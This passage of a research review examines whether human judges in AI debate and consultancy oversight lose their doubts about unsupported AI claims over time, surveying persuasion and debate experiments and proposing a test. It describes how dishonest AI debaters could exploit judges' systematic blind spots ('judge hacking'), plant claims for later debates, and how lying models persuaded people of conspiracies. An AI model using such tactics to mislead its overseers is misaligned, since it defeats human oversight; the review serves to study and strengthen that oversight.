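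Conspiracy theories are a partial exception. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Telling some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation to others as a debate. The AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers stopped it from using facts and reasoning. However, each of these groups had only about 130 people, and the researchers designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

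Participants in that experiment were mostly hearing good evidence against a false belief, so it was reasonable for them to be persuaded whatever the AI's motive. But people seem open to false AI arguments too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models allowed to lie also persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Participants rated those models as more informative than the ones that argued against the theories, and came away with more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect.

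#### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

A judge might also learn to discount an AI by seeing it get things wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on physics, probability and logic. Participants answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI before giving their final answers. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

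When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one, which was always wrong, 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn to doubt the unreliable AI, which persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the reliable one.

Judges in a real oversight protocol would seldom get feedback, because people use these protocols when nobody can easily check the answer. The rules of a debate tell the judge that one side may be defending a falsehood, something the participants had to discover for themselves. How much a judge discounts the arguments may therefore depend heavily on remembering those rules, since experience alone may not restore the discount if the judge forgets them.

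### More claims than a judge can check

A sleeper effect requires a message that is persuasive on its own, and AI arguments clearly are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, compared with a conversation that made no appeal, AI raised more than three times as much additional money for charity as the canvassers did.

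The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

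For a judge, checking so many claims is as much of a problem as the rhetoric. Nobody can verify 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, so most of them rest on the speaker's word. The judge would also have to remember each claim's source and standing. A length limit therefore does more than save reading time, as Kenton and colleagues found when they had to cap their critic's objections.

### What remains after weeks and months

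In an even larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. In the first of three experiments, they contacted participants again a month later and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

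Lin and colleagues found a similar decline in election experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. A conversation of about six minutes moved American voters nearly four points towards a presidential candidate, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. About a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted voters again weeks later. The immediate effect in Canada and Poland was about ten points, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

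Chen and colleagues found slower decay in their experiment on college tuition. The chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, so 57 per cent remained. A video of a teacher making the case lost its influence at almost the same rate, which suggests that people forget an AI's arguments in the usual way.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts run by Hackenburg and his co-authors. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again.

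| Experiment | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | One month | Varied by conversation | Varied by conversation | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | Five weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), humans | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

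The rates don't form a single forgetting curve, because the topics, models and measures all differed. But every effect in the table shrank, and the AI's effect, unlike the human persuaders', was still detectable after most of a year.

#### Remembering the conversation vividly

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, measured opinions at more points. A GPT-3.5 chatbot talked to Americans about letting people buy and sell kidneys legally. It appealed to the good of society, moral duty or emotion, or it told a story. Sheen asked for their opinions again after one, seven and eighteen weeks.

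All four kinds of argument worked at first, and most still had an effect after a week. At seven weeks, only the stories had a detectable effect. When Sheen combined the groups, some change was still detectable at eighteen weeks. The sample shrank from 632 people to 350 over that time, so some arguments could still have had effects too small to detect.

A second experiment, with a follow-up after one week, looked at what people remembered. Those who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their minds more, but those who remembered the argument more accurately had not. This is only a correlation, since an engaging conversation could both be memorable and change people's opinions. Still, it counts against the idea that clearly remembering a conversation with an AI protects people from its influence by itself. The participants may have remembered the AI well and had no reason to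 doubt it. The result also suggests that an opinion can outlast an accurate memory of the reasons for it, which would make it hard for a judge to reassess those reasons.

Some lasting effects of AI could help a judge. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to make them more confident failed. If the same holds for beliefs a judge picks up from an advocate, an opponent's objections might have a longer-lasting effect than the brief notes in the sleeper-effect experiments.

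### Eight weeks of covert argument

Follow-ups to a single conversation can't show what happens when someone uses the same AI for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing this. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

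The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 21 percentage points, which shows that an obvious attempt to persuade can still be very effective. The comparison doesn't show that hiding a motive weakens an argument, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it.

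The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. That reassurance doesn't apply to oversight, because a judge's job is to read one persuasive argument after another, which puts judges in the same position as the third group.

The effects of repeated conversations don't necessarily accumulate, however. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Their conviction in their original views stayed largely stable. This may be partly because the software encouraged them to challenge the AI's statements in the first few turns, for example by asking whether it was sure.

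### Why a falling average can hide a rising belief

AI persuasion usually fades partially over time, but this does not rule out a sleeper effect, because the follow-ups mostly measured people who had accepted the AI's arguments without discounting them much. Participants in the contest with human experts did not know whether their partner was an AI. In Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis, agreement with discounted messages rose slightly over time, while agreement with trusted messages, the kind the AI follow-ups mostly tested, fell.

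Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures can show what would happen to people who did discount the AI. The table compares people who keep discounting it with people who stop completely. It assumes that an argument people don't discount moves opinion by 13.1 points, and that 60 per cent of the effect fades within a month, roughly as in Hackenburg's 2025 follow-up.

| Initial discount | Effect at first | After a month, discount kept | After a month, discount lost |
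|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| About half, as when people read the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 90 per cent | 1.3 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

People who discounted the argument by half would end up less persuaded than they were at first, even if the discount later disappeared completely. A researcher who saw their agreement fall from 6.3 to 5.2 points might conclude that the warning had lasted, when it had stopped working. Agreement would rise over time, producing an absolute sleeper effect, only if the discount had removed more of the argument's influence than time did, which in this example means a discount of more than 60 per cent.

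Such people could easily go unnoticed in an average. If one participant in ten discounted the argument by 90 per cent and the rest not at all, the average effect could fall from 11.9 to 5.2 points over the month while the influence on the sceptical tenth quadrupled.

It isn't clear who is most susceptible to AI persuasion. Jones and colleagues found that participants who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it best, while Carrillo and colleagues found that such people were more susceptible. Both findings could be true if these people resist at first and are persuaded later, since careful readers showed the clearest sleeper effects.

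The experiments that did produce a discount, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Orchinik and Rand, measured opinions only straight after the conversation. They show that a warning can halve an AI's influence that day, but not whether it still does a month later. A judge who gives an advocate's unsupported claim almost no weight would be in the bottom row of the table, with the most to lose if the doubt fades.

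## What have experiments with human judges measured?

Most persuasion experiments ask about political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. Oversight experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know, so the researchers can count how often an AI's arguments lead a judge to the right answer. People in these experiments judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser, although many of their verdicts are still wrong. Researchers have usually taken these measurements within minutes of the arguments, long before week 5 in the drug-trial example.

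### Early experiments

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how people without expertise in a subject could get correct and helpful answers from experts in it. Later researchers used reading-comprehension questions about long stories.

In the first experiments with stories, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate when the judges lacked full access to the text, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. A year later, judges in the science-fiction experiment by Michael and colleagues were clearly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers had hired half of New York University's debate team to argue.

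In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, however, Recchia and colleagues report that judges in Khan's study agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a perfectly persuasive one would leave the judge with 50 per cent accuracy. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and the honest side may benefit more.

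### One debate per person

In the story experiments, the judge was handicapped mainly by not having the text. Carro and colleagues instead chose judges who lacked expertise. They wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 subtopics in ten areas of science and technology. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the government banned the flights and so constrained an existing market. According to the false one, it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of about 100 words.

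The researchers analysed judgements from 507 people across five versions of the experiment. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft existed, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers who were right and wrong. Participants then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They read the debate, answered a question to show they had paid attention, and chose again.

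The main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single consultant. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Gave up a wrong answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Gave up a right answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
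| Average confidence | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |

The rise after debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because these judges started below 50 per cent. If all 92 had tossed a coin for their second answer, about 46 would have been right, and the 53 who were right is not clearly more than that.

The answers that judges abandoned are better evidence that debate helped. The debate judges were more than three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. The consultancy judges abandoned right and wrong answers about equally often, as they would have by tossing a coin. They also gained the most confidence, although their accuracy had not improved.

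People who had read a debate were still more likely to answer its question correctly when they were more confident. Overall, 61.3 per cent of their answers were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence rating of 85 or higher. Nearly three quarters of the answers fell below that threshold.

Each person judged only one debate, so the design excluded drift, which requires a judge to return to a subject after time has passed.

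#### From one question to a related one

Another 89 people read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic in the same area. For example, after the debate about supersonic policy, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had been in service had good reason to choose the commercial flight.

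Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure was 49 to 67 per cent, so the researchers could not rule out chance. They nevertheless suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because judges did about as well on the related question as other judges did on the debated one. But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is too wide to show whether judges carried over most of what they learned or very little of it.

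This part of the experiment comes closest to the drug judge's situation in week 5, when an old debate affects a new question. Carrying over a lesson helps if the lesson is true, but a judge could carry over the losing side's claim in the same way. The experiment also made carrying over easier than usual. The researchers told each debater to argue consistently with a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked, and that position was directly relevant to the next question. That question came right after the debate, while the judge could still remember who had argued what.

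#### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. For the voting results, they took the answers that 216 people had given alone after reading a debate, put these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. In a weighted vote, more confident judges counted for more. Some of the answers came from the debate experiment described above. The rest came from two other experiments, in which people answered alone and then discussed the debate, either with other people or with two language models that argued for opposite sides.

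| | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | not calculated |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | not calculated |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first two rows count groups and the last two count individuals. Weighting by confidence gave the highest accuracy, but after the debate it was correct for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority was. Both kinds of voting improved significantly, by 19.4 points.

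Part of that improvement is arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each judge is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 43 per cent of the time. If a debate raises each judge to 60 per cent, the majority rises to about 65 per cent. The panel gains 22 points while its members gain 15, because voting exaggerates whatever most judges tend to do. The real panels fit this pattern, since their members improved by 13 points individually. Voting also makes a panel less accurate than its members when most of them are wrong.

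Discussion did not detectably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. People who discussed the debate with models also became more confident, and their small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

In similar experiments with model judges, discussion tended to move the minority towards the majority view. When every judge was a copy of the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The model judges were given their true or false beliefs through written instructions,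 so these results are only a rough guide to how people with different beliefs would behave.

### Judges with firm beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because many people have firm views about it. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true, and the researchers compared their answers with findings in scientific journals.

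GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had reference material to cite. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions in both protocols. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating at the start of each session and again at the end, about 11 minutes later. The table shows the percentage of right answers in 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' prior beliefs | Debate | Consultancy |
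|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference among sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in each group. The gap was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics somewhat more accurate.

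Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one in about 13 per cent of debates and 36 per cent of consultancies. The sceptics showed no clear difference.

The consultancy sessions also give a rough measure of how well people resist a lone AI advocate. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49 per cent of those judges were still right at the end. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 per cent of judges switched to the right answer. So judges responded to the quality of the case, but a false case still persuaded about half of those who had started with the right answer. These judges discounted the consultant's arguments so little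 that forgetting the source later could make little difference.

Debate also produced better confidence ratings. Researchers often score confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

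The judges in this experiment returned to the same subject repeatedly and completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies each. An argument from one session could have affected a later one, which is the effect research on drift would look for. But Rahman and colleagues measured how beliefs changed within each session, so their accuracy figures don't distinguish between what a judge took from earlier sessions and what the judge already believed.

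### Research that makes people surer

Unlike the judges described so far, the 106 British freelancers in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues had time to investigate for themselves. They had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online, or about 16 hours in total. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

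Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it and after their research. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

People who checked the AI's answers were no more accurate than if they had always accepted them. They were right 74 per cent of the time without the list of suggested questions and 73 per cent with it, while always accepting the AI's answer would have scored 75 per cent. The list may have failed because it was mediocre. For the cases where the AI was wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions would help a non-expert discover the mistake.

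After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. However, many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and they took this as support for its answer. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

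An unsuccessful search for mistakes supports an answer more strongly if the search was likely to find them. Suppose a layperson would find a contradiction in one in ten cases where the AI is wrong, and never where it is right. The chance of finding nothing is then 100 per cent if the answer is right and 90 per cent if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so a person who gave the AI's answer a 75 per cent chance of being right should move to about 77 per cent. If an expert who would catch nine mistakes in ten found nothing, the same person should move to about 97 per cent. The participants were working in fields they did not know, so their failed searches were probably closer to the layperson's.

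Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Searching this way could be especially misleading for a judge who has to remember why a claim is doubtful. The judge in the drug trial might spend 20 minutes looking for the reason the patients left, find nothing against the advocate's explanation, and later remember having looked into it. That memory could easily feel like a reason to believe the claim, although the experiment did not test what participants remembered.

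Hearing the other side may help with this problem. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, reported in the longer version by Recchia and colleagues, some participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They did better than other participants when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall.

#### The choice of comparison

Debate compares well with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, but someone using a real AI system would usually get the system's best answer. This second arrangement, called open consultancy, is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had outperformed open consultancy with a leading model.

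In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 57.6 per cent of the time after a debate. Five commercial models were right between about 85 and 93 per cent of the time when they answered the questions directly, with no debate and no instructions to hold false beliefs. A person who wanted the right answer would have done much better to ask one of those models and accept its answer.

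Debate still has a purpose, which is to supervise systems whose answers people have no independent reason to trust. Deferring to a system works only while it is both knowledgeable and honest. If judges do best in an experiment by deferring, the experiment can't show that human judgement adds anything. Experiments in which the consultant is wrong half the time may also exaggerate how much debate would help in practice.

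### Errors that a dishonest debater could find

A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time may be good enough for training, given enough verdicts, if the mistakes are random, such as slips caused by tiredness. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a theoretical paper, models the human judge as a function that returns answers with some randomness, which a protocol can average out by asking enough times. Systematic errors don't average out, because the judge makes the same mistake whenever the same kind of question comes up. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists cognitive biases, limited attention and moral blind spots as possible causes of these errors.

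According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Judge hacking means exploiting flaws in the judge's reasoning. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a large claim into smaller ones and dispute those in turn, until they reach one that the judge can decide.

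An invented example shows why average accuracy can be a poor guide here. Suppose an answer rests on 20 smaller claims, and the judge has a blind spot for one claim in 20, chosen at random. If the debaters dispute a random claim, the judge goes wrong 5 per cent of the time. But suppose a dishonest debater knows the judge's blind spots and can choose which claim to dispute. It can then win whenever at least one of the 20 claims falls in a blind spot:

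1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The same judge, with the same blind spots, can now be deceived in 64 per cent of cases. A debater can find these blind spots without understanding the judge's psychology, because training that rewards winning would favour whatever arguments happened to work.

The experiments with human judges come closer to measuring the 5 per cent than the 64 per cent. Carro and colleagues chose the statements their debaters defended, and nobody had trained the debaters against these particular judges. Carro and colleagues accept that their results concern average cases. Voudouris and his co-authors, however, consider the worst cases a debater could reach to be crucial. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk, since the same argument is less likely to fool people with different blind spots. Larger juries would not help if their members shared the error. This was the case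 with panels of identical models, where voting preserved the majority's false belief and going from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

Drift would produce systematic errors of this kind. A judge who came to believe that the patients who dropped out of the drug trial had moved away would make the same mistake in every later debate where the dropouts mattered, and collecting more verdicts would not correct it. Other judges of the same early debate might make the mistake too.

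### Accuracy at the end of the session

Measuring belief right after a debate makes sense if the verdict immediately becomes a reward, because what the judge believes a month later can't change that reward. This measurement is less informative about people who judge the same subject repeatedly or use old conclusions in a safety assessment.

In all three recent experiments, the last measurement came at the end of the work on a question. Carro and colleagues took it just after the debate or the discussion that followed, and Rahman and colleagues took it at the end of an 11-minute session. Recchia and colleagues studied the same people for several weeks but gave them new questions each day. Participants gave their final rating on a question after about 20 minutes of research, and the researchers did not return to the question later to see whether the participant's belief had changed.

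The experiments also measure judges' answers to the whole question, while drift affects single claims. A judge in week 1 could correctly decide that the drug trial did not establish safety, perhaps because it was too small, and still leave with the impression that the dropouts had moved away. The verdict would count as a success in any of these experiments. To detect that impression, researchers would have to ask about the dropouts separately, both on the day and weeks later.

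## Where could drift distort oversight, and how would one measure it?

A leftover impression that the patients moved away does harm only when the judge relies on it. How easily that happens depends mainly on how long ago the judge read the claim and whether they can still check the transcript. A reviewer who forms an opinion of a system over many months has much more opportunity to drift than a judge who decides on the spot.

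### Deciding with the transcript on the screen

Judges who give a verdict straight after the arguments can look up who said what, even if the debate runs over several sittings, as it could in the science-fiction experiment. Michael and colleagues did not list forgetting among the causes they found for wrong verdicts. In 38 per cent of the wrong verdicts on debates between people, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25 per cent, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

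A verdict given immediately can still contain drift from earlier cases, and training could pass that drift on to a model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes that a model will simulate human judges and decide who wins each debate. The sketch therefore needs evidence that the judges make only limited systematic errors, and separate evidence that the model reproduces their judgements faithfully. If the judges had drifted, the model could copy them perfectly and still be wrong, and researchers who checked only how well it predicted human verdicts would not detect the error.

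### Deciding from memory

The risk grows if the judge reads a debate on Monday and gives a verdict on Wednesday without rereading it. Jurors who have read about a case in the news similarly have to keep the news apart from the evidence. Ruva and McEvoy (2008), in *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making*, had mock jurors read news articles, some of which contained publicity about a murder case. Five days later the jurors watched a video of the trial. Half gave their verdicts straight away and then said whether various pieces of information had come from the trial or the news. The other half did both two days later.

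The jurors who waited made more mistakes about sources, but their ratings of the defendant's guilt were no different. People can evidently lose track of where information came from without changing their minds. This is only partly reassuring, because the publicity had influenced verdicts overall. Many jurors may never have discounted it, so forgetting its source would not have changed their ratings. The two-day delay was also short compared with the gap between the judge's cases in weeks 1 and 5.

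### Returning to the same subject

Judges who see many debates on related questions are more exposed to drift, because they no longer have the earlier transcripts and nobody in the new debate knows which old claims they remember. In *Effects of Pre-trial Publicity and Jury Deliberation on Juror Bias* (2007), mock jurors wrongly remembered some of what they had read in the news as evidence from the trial. A judge might likewise remember the advocate's explanation for the dropouts as a finding in the published trial report.

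In a debate, the judge rejects claims from both sides, so the effects of fading doubts may partly cancel out. But a good judge rejects more of the claims that support the wrong answer, so drift would still help wrong answers more than right ones. Consultancy has only one advocate, so nothing offsets the drift.

Ordinary training would probably not teach a debater to plant claims for later use. It rewards a debater for what it wrote in the debate it has just won, and a claim planted in week 1 would help only in week 5. Drift could still benefit a debater by accident, and a system that planned across debates could exploit it deliberately.

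### Forming a view of a whole system

A reviewer of a safety assessment combines many judgements into one. The debate-based sketch of such an assessment divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as a proof or an experiment. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. A reviewer who works through the document sees each doubt next to the claim it concerns. Drift becomes a problem when the reviewer later answers a broad question about the system from a general impression.

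Small changes in belief can add up at this stage. Suppose that a system is safe only if five independent claims are all true, and that the reviewer, after allowing for doubts, gives each an 80 per cent chance. The joint chance is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the doubts fade and each figure rises to 86 per cent, the joint chance rises to about 47 per cent. No single change looks alarming, but together they move the reviewer from thinking the system is probably unsafe to thinking it is almost as likely to be safe as not.

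In the sketch, developers also reset the AI agent and its datacentre between research projects, partly so that misleading statements in one paper cannot build on those in another. But reviewers still carry memories from one project to the next, so they could combine half-remembered claims from several papers even if the agents that wrote those papers never shared information.

### Do judges resemble the people who show sleeper effects?

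In Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis, agreement with a discounted message rose most, by about 0.25 standard deviations, when people had the motivation or knowledge to think about the message and learned only afterwards why they should doubt it. Judges fit this description well because their job is to be accurate, they learn more about a subject with every case, and they may read an argument several times. The most specific doubts also tend to come late, since an opponent can rebut a claim only after someone has made it.

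The timing of a judge's careful thinking may matter too. In a second experiment, Mazursky and Schul asked some participants to imagine using an advertised product and to think through the arguments for it before they read a disclaimer. Their agreement later rose by 0.77, compared with 0.12 among participants who did this thinking after the disclaimer. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller.

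Putting the doubt first may not be enough to protect an attentive judge. Hannah and Sternthal (1984) named the source before the message and still found a rise of 0.82 in one experiment. Shortly before measuring opinions, they had asked participants several questions about the message and several about the source, which made them pay close attention to both. Most other experiments that gave the doubt first found no rise.

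Judges also differ from these participants in ways that should reduce drift. A judge expects advocacy from the first line, whereas someone reading an ordinary-looking article may take it at face value until they learn at the end that it is false. The judge therefore has a reason to question each claim while reading, but still has to work out which claims lack support. A debate judge also reads a full opposing case and may be able to consult the text again.

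Almost none of the older experiments had this back-and-forth. Papageorgis (1963) came closest by placing reservations inside the message. Agreement fell by 0.09 for one topic and rose by 0.24 for another, but the samples were too small to rule out a large change in either direction for either topic.

The figure of 0.25 is therefore a reasonable first guess for a consultancy judge who learns late that a persuasive claim has no support. The figure for debate is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

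### When a fading doubt changes the verdict

A change in belief about one claim affects a verdict only as far as the verdict depends on that claim. The drug trial shows how to work this out, with invented numbers. In week 5 the judge has to decide whether longer use of the drug is safe, and the right answer is that it is not. If the patients really left the trial for unrelated reasons, the judge would give the wrong answer an 80 per cent chance of being correct. If they did not, the judge would give it 40 per cent. The judge's overall probability for the wrong answer is then:

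P(wrong answer) = P(claim) × 0.8 + (1 − P(claim)) × 0.4

In week 1, the judge gave the advocate's claim a probability of 0.15. This gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the judge correctly rejects it. If the judge's belief in the claim has drifted to 0.30 by week 5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.52. The judge would then accept the wrong answer without having seen any new evidence about the dropouts.

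To justify that rise, the judge would need to have learned that the advocate was about 2.4 times as likely to make the claim if it was true as if it was false. But the advocate would have made it either way, so the judge has come to treat an assertion with no evidential value as moderately good evidence.

The damage depends on how developers use the verdict. If the winner gets the whole reward, the six-point change moves it from the honest debater to the dishonest one. If each debater's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer, the dishonest debater gains only 0.06.

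The example also requires more drift than the older research suggests. Suppose judges' beliefs about such a claim have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A rise of 0.25 standard deviations is then about 6 points, which would take the judge from 0.15 to about 0.21. The judge would put the wrong answer at about 0.485 and still reject it. At the average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, the wrong answer would gain less than one point. Drift of the size found in most experiments would therefore flip only close verdicts, unless several remembered claims shifted the verdict in the same direction.

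### When losing a doubt helps

Drift improves accuracy when the judge's original discount was too harsh. If longer use of the drug really is safe, the judge's doubt initially led to the wrong verdict. By the same arithmetic, the probability of the right answer then rises from 0.46 to 0.52 as that doubt fades.

Judges sometimes distrust AI systems too much. Michael and colleagues found that judges questioning a GPT-4 consultant were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. They suggest that the consultant lied badly enough to give itself away, but could not fully dispel judges' suspicion when it was honest. With only 76 sessions, the difference could be due to chance. The pattern was also reversed with human consultants, who deceived judges 40 per cent of the time when they argued for the wrong answer.

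In the debates between people, judges who were less than 90 per cent sure tended to be right more often than their stated confidence implied. If some of their doubts about the winning side had faded, their confidence might have matched their accuracy better.

Forgetting is a poor way to correct excessive doubt, however, because it can make judges more trusting of false claims as well as true ones. A judge who becomes more trusting of everything a consultant said will be more accurate in sessions where the consultant was honest and less accurate in the others. An experiment on drift therefore has to measure changes in judges' accuracy as well as in how much they believe.

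Much forgetting makes no difference at all, either because the judge forgets the claim too or because no later question depends on it.

### Designing a test

To test for drift, researchers need a claim they know to be true or false, a good reason to doubt it, and a later question that depends on it. Carro and colleagues' published materials would be a good starting point because they group related questions by subject. Researchers could add one unsupported claim to each debate, similar to the one about the dropouts. Some of these claims should be false and others true, to separate harmful drift from helpful drift.

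The warning would be a short statement that nothing in the evidence supports the claim. Researchers would randomly assign judges to one of four versions, then test half of each group on the same day and the other half five weeks later.

| What the judge reads | What the group shows |
|---|---|
| The warning, then the claim | Whether an early doubt lasts |
| The claim, then the warning | Whether a late doubt fades |
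| The claim with no warning | How persuasive the claim is, and how fast it loses influence anyway |
| No debate | How beliefs change for reasons unrelated to the debate |

Earlier researchers often left out the last two groups. Only 44 per cent of the data sets that Kumkale and Albarracín analysed had a group that read the message without any cue, and 42 per cent had a group that read no message. Without both, researchers can't calculate how much of a claim's influence the warning removes:

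share removed = 1 − (belief with warning − belief with no debate) ÷ (belief without warning − belief with no debate)

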